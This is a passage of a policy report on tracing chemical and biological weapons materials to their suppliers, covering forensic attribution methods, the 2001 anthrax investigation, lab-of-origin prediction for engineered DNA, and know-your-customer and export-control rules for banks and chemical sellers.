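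The court convicted him of complicity in mustard-gas attacks in 1987 and 1988. By then, Iraq had relied on him for all its new supplies for at least two years, while using hundreds of tonnes of mustard gas. This kind of inference gets stronger with each attack, because it becomes less likely that Iraq was still using an older supplier's stock. The court did not need proof that a particular bomb came from a particular shipment, which this inference cannot provide.

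The trial court sentenced Van Anraat to 15 years, the appeal court raised this to 17, and the Supreme Court then cut six months, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. Both lower courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide, the trial court because the prosecution could not prove genocidal intent. The Hague District Court (2011) held that the state could confiscate his estimated profits. A civil court awarded 16 victims €25,000 each, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay Euro 25.000,00 in damages* by Prakken d'Oliveira, the victims' lawyers.

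A later case failed in the district court even though the claimants, Iranian victims of Iraqi mustard gas, could say where the chemical had come from. The same law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, represents them, and reports in *Appeal hearing in case against Melchemie et al* (2026) that the Dutch company Melchemie sold Iraq 1,850 tonnes of another precursor, ordered between 1982 and 1984. The court dismissed the claim in November 2023 because it could not establish that Melchemie knew, or should have understood, that Iraq was using the chemical for mustard gas. It ordered a second supplier to pay compensation, but that company had not appeared to defend itself, according to AP's *Dutch court orders company to compensate 5 Iranian victims*. The appeal court heard the Melchemie case in June 2026, and the argument was again about what the company had known.

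### Impurity and isotope profiles

Where the paperwork is missing or false, chemists can compare the substance with samples of known origin. *75 years of forensic profiling* (Tittarelli, Dagoli and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to 1948, when scientists set out to determine where opium came from. Drug laboratories now make such comparisons routinely. Australia, for example, has established signatures for heroin, cocaine and amphetamine-type drugs, according to *State-of-the-Art Analytical Approaches for Illicit Drug Profiling in Forensic Investigations*.

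Researchers try to link a chemical weapons sample to a production method, a batch, a particular precursor or a known stockpile. They use two kinds of evidence, which *Source Attribution of the Chemical Warfare Agent Soman Using Position-Specific Isotope Analysis* calls extrinsic and intrinsic signatures. Extrinsic signatures are impurities and additives left over from the starting materials and the production process. They are of little use without reference data showing whose product normally contains them.

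Intrinsic signatures are in the molecules themselves. Atoms of the same element can have slightly different weights. These variants are called isotopes, and their proportions vary with the raw material. A chemical reaction changes these proportions only a little, so a finished product can keep some of its precursor's profile. The usual instrument measures average isotope proportions across the whole molecule. The soman study used magnetic resonance to measure them at individual positions, which gives investigators more features to compare.

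In *Route Determination of Sulfur Mustard Using Nontargeted Chemical Attribution Signature Screening* (2021), Höjer Holmgren, Mörén and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency tested how well software could recognise a production method from impurities. They analysed samples made in 11 ways and trained two algorithms on the results. In separate tests, the algorithms correctly classified two out of two and nine out of nine new samples. These tests were very small, and a method that was right only 72% of the time would still get nine out of nine about once in twenty attempts. The researchers also found it harder to tell how somebody had made the precursor than how they had turned it into the finished agent. That is a serious limitation for supplier tracing, because the precursor is usually what a company sold.

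Tracing an agent to its source also requires a suitable sample. Blood or tissue can prove that a victim was exposed, but the agent and its impurities have normally broken down or left the body, as *Adduct of the blistering warfare agent sesquimustard with human serum albumin* explains, so source attribution has so far relied on environmental samples. A good match to a manufacturer's batch would still only narrow the search to that batch's buyers, and investigators would need sales records to narrow it further.

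### Comparing strains: the 2001 anthrax letters

Microbes sometimes make errors when they copy their DNA to divide, and their descendants inherit those errors. Investigators can therefore compare the genome of a recovered microbe with those of laboratory stocks. A stock with the same rare errors is probably related to the recovered microbe.

The largest test of this method followed the anthrax letters posted in the United States in autumn 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI later asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to examine the science. In its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the council agreed that scientists had correctly identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, first isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. That narrowed the search only as far as the laboratories that had the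 strain, and the FBI identified 15 in the United States and three abroad.

Scientists grew spores from the letters on plates and noticed that some colonies looked different from the rest. They found the mutations responsible and developed tests for four of them. The FBI used subpoenas to collect Ames samples from the laboratories, and eight of the 1,059 viable samples contained all four mutations. The Justice Department said that the material in the letters completely matched only RMR-1029, a flask at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and cultures grown from it. It called the flask the parent of the material in the letters.

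The Council's committee accepted that the results were consistent with this but said that they "did not definitively demonstrate such a relationship". It had several reasons:

- The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility.
- The instructions to laboratories for preparing samples were too imprecise to ensure that they all did it the same way, so a sample might not represent the flask it came from.
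- Laboratories had shared and mixed their stocks, some samples were of unknown origin, and several might have come from one flask. The eight matches were not eight independent findings.
- The committee could not conclude that the FBI had found every laboratory with the strain.
- Scientists had not checked material from all four recovered letters for all four mutations.

Physical and chemical tests added little. Radiocarbon dating showed that the material in one letter was produced after 1998. Isotope analysis failed to establish where the spores were grown, because too many variables, such as the water and the growth medium, affected the result.

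Even a certain match would have pointed to people with access to the flask or to cultures descended from it, but would not have identified the sender. The committee found that the flask was not the immediate source of the powder, so someone would have had to take material from the flask or one of those cultures and grow more. The Justice Department concluded in 2010, from the criminal investigation as well as the genetics, that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who maintained the flask, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so the case never went to trial. The committee took no position on his guilt.

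Later technology could have made the genetic comparison more exact. A satisfactory genome sequence of the anthrax would have cost $500,000 at the time, according to *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*. Sequencing became much cheaper during the investigation, and the committee thought newer methods might strengthen or weaken the link to the flask.

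### Attributing engineered DNA to a laboratory

The bacteria in the letters were not engineered. An engineered organism's DNA contains a further kind of evidence. Biologists who want the same result can choose different genes, different control sequences, different DNA sequences that encode the same protein, and different assembly methods. Their choices reflect training and habit. Few are unusual on their own, but the combination can be distinctive.

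Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on 42,364 engineered sequences from 2,230 laboratories. The sequences came from Addgene, a repository through which researchers share plasmids, small rings of DNA commonly used to carry genes. The network ranked the laboratories by how likely each was to have designed a new sequence. Its first choice was right 48% of the time, compared with about 0.04% for a random guess, and its top ten included the right laboratory 70% of the time. By 2020 Alley and colleagues had raised first-choice accuracy to 70% among more than 1,000 laboratories, according to *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*. Their system also estimated its own uncertainty, which matters when investigators combine the result with other evidence.

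Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) report in *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* that the best teams in this public competition improved on earlier models by ten percentage points in both first-choice and top-ten accuracy. The organisers also measured how confidently a model could rule laboratories out. Investigators may find that more useful than a single name, since it shows where they can stop looking.

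Camargo and Soares (2021), in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, trained a model that included the laboratory that engineered a plasmid in its top ten predictions 90% of the time. Plasmids are circular, so a written sequence can begin at any point, and they trained the model on versions with different starting points. With only a tenth of the sequences, its top ten still included the right laboratory 76% of the time.

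These 2021 results still appear to be the best published for identifying which laboratory designed a sequence. They are based on plasmids that researchers deposited openly and had no reason to disguise. A model of this kind ranks only the laboratories it has examples from, so a group that has never shared a plasmid may not be on the list. Even a correct attribution may lead to a laboratory that had nothing to do with the misuse, because Addgene distributes plasmids and hundreds of other laboratories may have used a sequence since it was designed years ago.

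AI design tools also make tracing harder, because the design choices visible in a sequence may now come from a model that thousands of people use. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, warns that AI could be used to design agents that existing methods cannot attribute, and says the country is "still not fully ready" to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack.

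Some recent research tries to watermark DNA as a model writes it. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) adapts SynthID, a watermarking method, to two models that write DNA six letters at a time. At each step, a secret key slightly biases the choice among possible continuations. No single choice looks odd, but anyone with the key can detect the pattern over a long sequence without the model, the prompt or any logs. The verifier must first work out where each six-letter block begins, because the finished DNA does not show it.

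The researchers' test detected all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, even after they had changed, added or deleted one letter. Someone trying to remove the mark would probably change more than one letter. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a similar proof of concept for proteins, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. A watermark identifies only the model that generated a sequence, so investigators would still need the operator's records to find the user. The method also doesn't work for models whose developers don't add a watermark.

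In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the record outside the DNA. Design software would log how a sequence was designed and sign the log with a cryptographic key tied to the user's hardware, so that later changes could be detected. A DNA supplier could then ask for the log along with the order. Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They are more worried that nobody is in place to run the shared system, that the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and that few institutions have the staff to read the logs and act on them.

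## How a know-your-customer check works

Many of Conflict Armament Research's traces ended at traders who could not, or would not, say which customer had received a particular lot. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the seller records the customer's name, with some evidence that it is real, before shipping the goods. Banks have done these checks for longer than most other businesses and under more detailed rules, and sellers of goods have borrowed much of their procedure.

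### The parts of a bank's check

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 first required US banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. The Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, later wrote international recommendations on customer checks that most countries have put into law in some form. *General Provisions* (2024), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, has separate sections on customer identification, beneficial owners and the reports that banks must file.

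The bank first establishes that the customer exists and is who it claims to be. For a person, it collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number and checks them against a passport or an independent database. For a company, it looks at the registration documents.

Registration shows that a company exists but often not who owns or controls it, so the bank also looks for the beneficial owners. The US rule for banks counts anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who manages it. The bank therefore needs all four partners' names if each owns a quarter, but only the manager's name if five partners own a fifth each.

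The bank then asks what the account is for, so it can compare the customer's later behaviour with the answer. A café that said it expected a few thousand dollars a week in card payments will stand out if it sends $300,000 to a dealer in machine tools.

The bank uses these answers, along with the customer's country and line of business, to assign a risk rating, which determines how thoroughly it checks the customer. A pensioner's savings account gets basic checks. A company with owners in several offshore jurisdictions may have to show where its money came from and wait for a senior manager's approval.

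The bank monitors the account for as long as it is open. Software compares payments with the customer's stated business and with lists of sanctioned parties, and staff review whatever it flags. If they suspect a crime, the bank reports it to a national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank needs grounds for suspicion but not proof, and it must not tell the customer about the report. The Financial Action Task Force recommends that banks keep identification and transaction records for at least five years so that investigators can reconstruct past payments.

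### When the product leaves the seller's sight

A bank holds its customer's money, so it sees each payment through the account and can refuse the next one. After a chemical distributor ships an order, it gets no further information unless the customer orders again, complains or lets a salesperson visit, so its monitoring depends mostly on repeat orders and requests for service.

That makes the question about purpose more important, because the seller may never get a chance to correct a false answer. Purpose is easier to check for goods than for money, because a product has a limited range of sensible uses. A seller that knows the trade can judge whether the quantity and specification fit the customer's factory.

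The seller also has to check more parties than a bank does. A bank mainly checks the account holder and the people who own or control it, while an exporter may have to check a purchaser, a freight agent, a consignee and an end user. If the purchaser resells the goods, it is up to the purchaser to check the next buyer.

Reporting requirements are also weaker than those for US banks, which would normally have to file a report if they had the same suspicion about a customer. BIS's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* tells a seller with unresolved doubts either to refrain from the transaction or to submit the facts to the agency. A seller can therefore turn down a suspicious order without reporting it, and the buyer can try another supplier that doesn't know about the refusal.

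Banks can fill part of this gap because they handle the payments for the goods. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) advised them to check customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of firms that had shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. BIS recognised that a bank usually knows less than the exporter about what is being shipped, so it did not expect banks to look for red flags in every payment as it happened. They could review payments afterwards and use what they learned when the same customer next sent money.

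BIS made an exception for cross-border payments that probably relate to exports. It recommended immediately checking the names and addresses in these payments against a narrower set of lists, which includes those of people barred from exporting and certain foreign military-intelligence bodies. FinCEN also asks banks to put a standard code in any report about evasion of export controls, with a separate code for Russia, which makes the reports easier to find.

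### What counts as "knowledge"

Several US export controls apply only if the seller knows a particular fact about the transaction, for example that the goods are going to a weapons programme. A general prohibition also bars anyone from selling, financing or servicing controlled goods if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If knowledge meant certainty, sellers would be safest asking no questions.

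Deliberately avoiding the facts does not protect a supplier under US export rules, because the legal definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Under guidance to banks from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials may infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, the US law against bribing foreign officials uses the same concept, and prosecutors have decades of experience applying it.

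Suppose a dealer in laboratory pumps receives an order from a trading company with no laboratory. The buyer will not name its customer and wants the pumps sent to a freight warehouse near a border. The dealer does not know where the pumps will end up, but if it suspects diversion and decides not to ask because it might lose the sale, a prosecutor can argue that it knew. That argument would be much weaker if the dealer had asked, received a plausible contract with a named hospital and telephoned the hospital to confirm it.

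The definition gives no threshold for "high probability". It is also more lenient than a negligence standard, which would make a seller liable for missing something a careful person would have noticed. In 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" test and replacing the phrase "high probability", but its 2024 guidance still uses the old wording.

A company cannot protect itself by keeping its managers uninformed, because BIS can treat what one employee knows as the knowledge of the whole firm. In its guidance, BIS calls it "self-blinding" when a company tells sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use, and says that such a policy would usually count against the company in an enforcement case. Failing to give staff a way to report concerns to senior managers may also count as self-blinding.

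### Red flags and what the seller does about them

Once a seller sees a red flag, it can no longer rely on the customer's word alone and must inquire about the end use, end user or destination. The seller then reviews all the information it has, including the customer's answers. If that information explains the red flag, the seller can ship. If not, it should either drop the sale or submit all the facts to BIS in a licence application and wait. Shipping anyway is risky because BIS may treat the unresolved red flag as evidence of knowledge.

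An alert salesperson would notice many of the flags on BIS's list. A customer might offer cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance, want a product without knowing what it does, or turn down installation and training that are included in the price. All of these can be innocent. A factory with its own engineers, for example, may well not need the supplier's. The seller can ask who will install the machine, and a real factory should have little trouble answering.

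Some flags involve simple arithmetic. In one BIS example, a customer orders enough parts to service a hundred military items of a certain type in a country that has only two, so the remaining parts must be for somebody else.

Other flags require the seller to remember its former customers. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence for some or all US-controlled goods because of national security or foreign policy concerns. A new customer raises a flag if it shares managers or technical leaders with a listed company, particularly if the seller used to supply that company with something similar. It also raises a flag if it orders an item that the seller originally designed for a customer now on the list. These flags are useful because a listed firm can register a new company in days but will probably still need parts for the same machines.

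BIS has added more specialised red flags as its chip controls have grown. One is a request to service equipment that somebody has upgraded since the sale for a use that would need a licence. Under its November 2026 chip rule, a data centre's refusal to give enough information about its own customers is also a red flag, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Flags can also go out of date. One concerns helping foreign companies train AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are under export control, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the same rule removed that control.

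BIS warns banks that certain flags can by themselves establish knowledge. They include a customer that refuses to give details of its end users or owners, a company at the same address as a listed party, and a payment from a country of concern that is rerouted through another country at the last minute. A bank that cannot resolve such a flag should stop dealing with the parties involved.

The list of red flags is public, so smugglers can read it. A front company with a working website, a plausible order and a patient manager may raise none of the flags that depend on odd behaviour. To catch such a company, the seller needs information that the company does not control, and the most useful is often its owners' identity.

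### The 50% ownership test

For years, a company on the Entity List could avoid the restrictions by setting up a subsidiary. BIS applied them to the listed company and its branches, but not to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it by name. Listed companies could keep creating new subsidiaries as BIS added existing ones to the list.

The Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) and effective from 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned at least 50% by listed parties, counting their stakes together. The restrictions also pass down through layers of ownership. BIS modelled the ownership test on one that OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, has used for years.

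BIS gives an example with two tiers. Companies A and B are both on the Entity List, and C and D are not:

| Company | Owners | Stake held by restricted owners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A (35%), B (15%), others (50%) | 35% + 15% = 50% | Restricted |
| D | C (50%), others (50%) | 50% | Restricted |

Once C is restricted, its whole 50% stake in D counts, even though A and B, who together own half of C, have an economic interest of only 25% in D.

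Under the same method, a company can avoid restriction even when a listed company has a larger interest in it. In an example from the law firm Davis Polk, listed company A owns 49% of B and 40% of C, and B owns the other 60% of C. A's economic interest in C is about 69% (0.49 × 60% + 40%). But A's share of B is just under the threshold, so B's stake in C is not counted as restricted ownership, leaving only A's direct 40%. OFAC would not treat C as restricted, and Davis Polk expects BIS to take the same approach.

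If the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. In BIS's example, A needs a licence for all goods subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. B needs a licence only for goods on the Commerce Control List, and BIS considers each application individually. C and D face the same restrictions as A, although A's economic interest in D is only 17.5%.

The test is based on ownership, not control. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that a listed party that appoints most of a company's board but owns 30% of it does not bring the company under the rule. However, BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board members as a red flag. A bank checking beneficial ownership wants to know which people are behind a company, while an exporter needs to know whether any listed parties are among the owners and how much they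 hold in total.

The Affiliates Rule imposes strict liability, so a seller can violate it without knowing that the buyer has a listed owner, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* notes that BIS may consider knowledge when it sets the penalty. The government's combined screening list would no longer name every restricted company, so sellers would have to research ownership themselves. If a seller knows that a listed party has a stake in the buyer but cannot determine its size, the seller must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exemption that applies.

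BIS argued that companies should already be doing this work to comply with OFAC's rule, and estimated that the main Entity List changes would produce only 170 more licence applications a year. But Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), another law firm, points out that no screening tool has complete ownership data, and doubts that companies can fully comply if BIS punishes those whose tools missed an owner. The number of applications is also a poor measure of the burden, because a seller may have to research thousands of customers to find the few that need a licence.

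The rule was in force for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal in which China suspended its new controls on rare-earth minerals. On the last day, 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The United States and China had already extended their trade truce to the same date.

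Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) says that the rule's text has not changed and that the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. For now, a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically restricted unless BIS has named it. OFAC's test still applies to the parties it covers, however, and the older red flags remain in force. The National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining chip, which makes it hard for companies to decide how much to spend on ownership data.

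### Why most alarms are false

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if very few customers are malicious. Suppose suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders in a year and ten of them are from people who intend serious harm. A check flags 90% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It produces:

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the share of legitimate orders it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged order is malicious is:

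*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example, only 0.09% of alarms are real. Catching all ten malicious orders instead of nine would hardly change that share, because it would add one true alarm and still leave 10,000 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 112 would be real.

Sellers can cut false alarms by checking only the products that could do serious harm and by giving flagged orders a second, slower review. Suppose 20,000 of the orders are for high-risk products and include eight of the ten malicious ones. Suppose also that the second reviewers keep the flag on 90% of the malicious orders they see and 5% of the legitimate ones. All these figures are invented for illustration.

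| Procedure | Malicious orders flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all orders | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two stages on all orders | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% |
| One check on high-risk products | 7.2 | 200 | 3.5% |
| Two stages on high-risk products | 6.5 | 10 | 39% |

With both changes, investigators have about 16 cases to pursue instead of 10,000, and roughly two in five of those are malicious orders. But the system now misses three or four malicious orders instead of one. Two of the missed orders were for products that nobody checked, and buyers who learn which products get checks may order unchecked ones instead.

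The calculation also assumes that the second stage is as accurate on orders that passed the first stage as it would be on any others. It won't be if both stages rely on the same paperwork, because a false end-user certificate that the software accepted may also deceive the reviewer. The second stage should use new information, such as a site visit or a call to the end user on a phone number found independently.

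Workload is a large part of the argument for limiting the check to high-risk products. If reviewing a flagged order takes an hour, a single check on all products creates about 10,000 hours of work a year, enough for six full-time staff, who would see nine real cases between them. Staff who mostly review false alarms are likely to start clearing orders quickly. A single check on high-risk products creates about 207 hours of work a year, so the reviewer would have time to examine each order for much longer.

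### Cost and effect in banking

Banks have run this kind of system for decades, so their record is the best available guide to its costs and results. The US Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks in its 2020 report *Anti-Money Laundering*. Complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018 directly cost them between about $14,000 and $21 million each. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

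Know-your-customer checks can lead suppliers to turn away honest customers. World Bank surveys published in 2015 found that banks were closing the accounts of money-transfer companies, partly because of concerns about money laundering. Dropping a whole category of customer can be cheaper for a bank than working out which ones are honest. A supplier of chemicals or DNA could do the same to small firms and to laboratories in poorer countries.

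Critics say the system stops very little crime for the money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimates that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the sums recovered. These estimates are rough because nobody can observe total criminal income directly, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the recovered money to cover the costs.

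Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports led to further investigation. Some of the reports were presumably false alarms of the kind calculated above. Banks also have an incentive to report too much, because regulators may fine them for missing a criminal but seldom punish them for an unnecessary report.

Defenders reply that recovered money is the wrong measure, because if checks scared every criminal away from the banks, authorities would seize nothing. The measure also leaves out cases in which a bank record led police to a suspect or helped to convict one. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72% of staff said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is good evidence that investigators find the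 reports useful, though it doesn't show how many cases would have failed without them.

Deterrence is harder to measure, and it depends on how consistently firms apply the checks. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested that consistency for their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies and emailed thousands of company-registration firms in more than 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

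If 22% of the firms that reply ask for no documents, and each firm decides independently, a customer who gets replies from ten firms has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.78¹⁰) of finding at least one that asks for none. A determined buyer can keep asking, so stricter checks at careful firms will do little to stop them while careless firms sell the same product.

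## Customer checks and trade controls for chemicals

If one chemical supplier turns a buyer away, the buyer can try another unless the law puts the same duties on all suppliers. Industry trades in tens of thousands of chemicals, too many for any government to impose those duties for every one. Governments therefore list the chemicals that worry them most and set the duties according to how dangerous each one is and how much of it industry needs. Separate laws cover chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, and the same chemical can fall under more than one of them.

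### The three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for students, explains that the convention counts any chemical intended for weapons as a chemical weapon, and so bans it, even if the treaty doesn't list it. The treaty's three lists, called schedules, determine which companies must report to their government, which sites international inspectors routinely visit, and which countries can buy the chemicals.

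| Schedule | Contents | Who must declare | Routine inspection | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents and their closest precursors, with little or no civilian use | Almost anyone making more than 100 g a year | All declared sites | Banned |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and have some industrial use | Sites that make, process or consume more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites above ten times the declaration threshold | Banned |
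| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year | Allowed with an end-user certificate |

For Schedule 3 chemicals, only producers declare their sites. A factory that buys 500 tonnes a year and makes none has nothing to declare, so the seller may be the only outsider who knows about the purchase. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals also have to declare. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2013), a set of guides updated in September 2025, covers these plants as well as Schedule 2 and 3 plants.

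The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019, when nearly 5,000 sites were liable to inspection. That is about one site in twenty, although inspectors visit riskier sites more often. Schedule 2 sites get at least 48 hours' notice, and visits last up to four days. Schedule 3 sites get five days' notice, and visits last no more than one day.

The inspectors' final report, with the host government's comments, must reach the OPCW's director-general within 30 days, according to The Trench's *OPCW and industry*. If nothing needs clarifying, the director-general closes the inspection by letter. Inspectors check whether a site's activities match its declaration but do not vet its customers.

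The convention's one customer check applies to exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members. Before the export, the exporting government must get a certificate from the recipient state. The certificate contains the usual statement of use and promise not to pass the goods on, along with the type and quantity of the chemical and the end user's name and address. Members later agreed to waive it for mixtures containing 30% or less of the chemical and for consumer goods in retail packaging.

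This check now applies to very little trade because the OPCW has 193 members and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it. The treaty does not require a certificate when a front company in a member country buys Schedule 3 chemicals, although the exporting country's own law may require one.

Australia, for example, requires a permit for every import or export of a scheduled chemical, including trade with other members. Its foreign ministry, DFAT, describes the import permit as free, simple and quick to obtain. The permit serves largely to collect the figures that Australia must report to the OPCW.

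### The Australia Group's longer list

The Australia Group's controls on precursors apply whether or not the destination country is party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (1 October 2025) has 91 entries. Forty also appear in the convention's schedules, including the first entry, the ink solvent thiodiglycol. The list marks another 25 as outside the schedules and leaves the schedule column blank for the remaining 26. Many of the additional chemicals are everyday industrial goods, so an exporter can need a licence for a chemical that OPCW inspectors would not ask about.

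Exporters usually look up a chemical by its CAS number, an identifier from a widely used registry, but the Australia Group warns that these numbers are not reliable enough to identify controlled chemicals. A hydrate (the same chemical with water bound into its crystals), an isotopically labelled version or a mixture may have a different number, yet the control covers every form with the same structural formula. A sales system that checks only for the listed numbers could therefore pass an order that needs a licence, so someone trained in chemistry has to set up the checks.

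Because the group is voluntary, its list has no legal force until each member writes it into national law. Australia does so through its customs rules and the United States through the Commerce Control List. A supplier in a country outside the group may have no duty to check these orders unless its government has adopted the list.

### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The EU's explosives-precursor regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, covers domestic sales, which export controls do not. It has applied since February 2021. Members of the public can buy restricted precursors, such as hydrogen peroxide above a set concentration, only if their country runs a licensing scheme and has given them a licence. Anyone can buy the other listed precursors, but sellers must watch for suspicious orders.

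Suppose a commercial laundry orders several drums of strong hydrogen peroxide as bleach. The supplier has to:

- ask for proof of identity from the person who represents the laundry;
- record its line of business, company name, address and VAT number;
- obtain a statement of what the peroxide is for, and judge whether a laundry would plausibly use it that way;
- keep this information for 18 months after the sale and show it to inspectors on request.

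The supplier does not have to repeat the check for a year if later orders are similar. If the laundry suddenly triples its order, the supplier must check again. A private customer who wants the same product must show a licence and identification. The seller writes the quantity sold on the licence so that the customer cannot buy the full allowance again elsewhere.

The regulation lists grounds for suspicion, including a customer who cannot explain the intended use, wants an unusual combination of products, refuses to prove their identity or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller must report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours of judging it suspicious, even if it refused the sale. Police therefore learn about a refused buyer before that person has had much time to try another seller. The same deadline applies to significant thefts and losses. Unlike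 the EU rule, US export guidance contains no duty to report a refused sale.

Online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions and help their sellers comply, even if they never handle the goods. A marketplace can see when one account buys small amounts from five sellers, while each seller sees only its own sale.

*Know Your Customer!*, a leaflet that the UK's National Counter Terrorism Security Office has since withdrawn, suggested ways for shop staff to delay a sale when a customer seemed suspicious. Staff could offer to ring back after checking the stock, call the anti-terrorist hotline in the meantime, and note the customer's appearance, phone number and vehicle registration.

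A report is useful only if somebody acts on it. In December 2010, before the EU had rules on such reports, Norwegian customs gave the security service the names of 41 buyers who had ordered from a Polish chemical supplier. One was Anders Behring Breivik, whose purchase had cost about 120 kroner. The security service had not followed up the tip by July 2011, when he killed 77 people with a bomb and guns. One real threat among 41 names is a far better ratio than most screening systems achieve, so the failure lay in the follow-up. But that ratio is known only in hindsight, and the purchase must have looked trivial at the time.

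Eighteen months is a short time to keep records. Records kept that long would have covered much of the Islamic State material that Conflict Armament Research traced, but they would not help trace a chemical that someone had stored for three years.

### Drug precursors in the United States and the EU

The rules on drug precursors are older and implement a 1988 United Nations convention. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) splits the chemicals into two lists. List I chemicals are generally more important to making drugs, and List II chemicals are mostly solvents and reagents. Companies that make or distribute List I chemicals must register with the DEA.

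The EU uses four categories. A company needs a licence to handle Category 1 chemicals and can supply them only to others with a licence. Many handlers of Category 2 chemicals need only register. The controls on Categories 3 and 4, which cover bulk industrial chemicals and certain medicines, apply mainly to exports.

| | EU explosives precursors | EU drug precursors | US drug precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
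| What a business customer provides | Identity, line of business, intended use | Signed declaration of specific use (Categories 1 and 2) | Identity, and evidence that the business exists |
| When the seller reports suspicion | Within 24 hours | Immediately | At the earliest practicable opportunity, then in writing within 15 days |
| How long the seller keeps records | 18 months | 3 years | 2 years |

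The US identity check can be minimal. For a domestic order, DEA rules let a seller confirm that a business exists by looking in a telephone directory or asking the local chamber of commerce. A front company with a listed phone number or a chamber membership could pass. The EU declaration is more demanding because the customer must commit to a particular use, which the seller can compare with later orders. A regular Category 2 customer can give one declaration for a year if the same seller has supplied it at least three times in the previous twelve months and the quantities are normal.

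These EU regulations apply directly in all 27 member states, but penalties and licensing times vary, according to *Nemo Censetur Ignorare Legem*, a legal guide for research chemists (Bianchi, Campalani and colleagues, 2025). The guide describes end-user declarations as standard practice for many laboratory chemicals. Researchers worry about the paperwork and are rarely trained in the law. A seller may therefore receive many badly completed declarations from honest customers, which makes a false one harder to notice.

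The drug trade offers better evidence than chemical weapons do on whether precursor controls work, because there is more of it to measure. In 1995 US authorities shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months.

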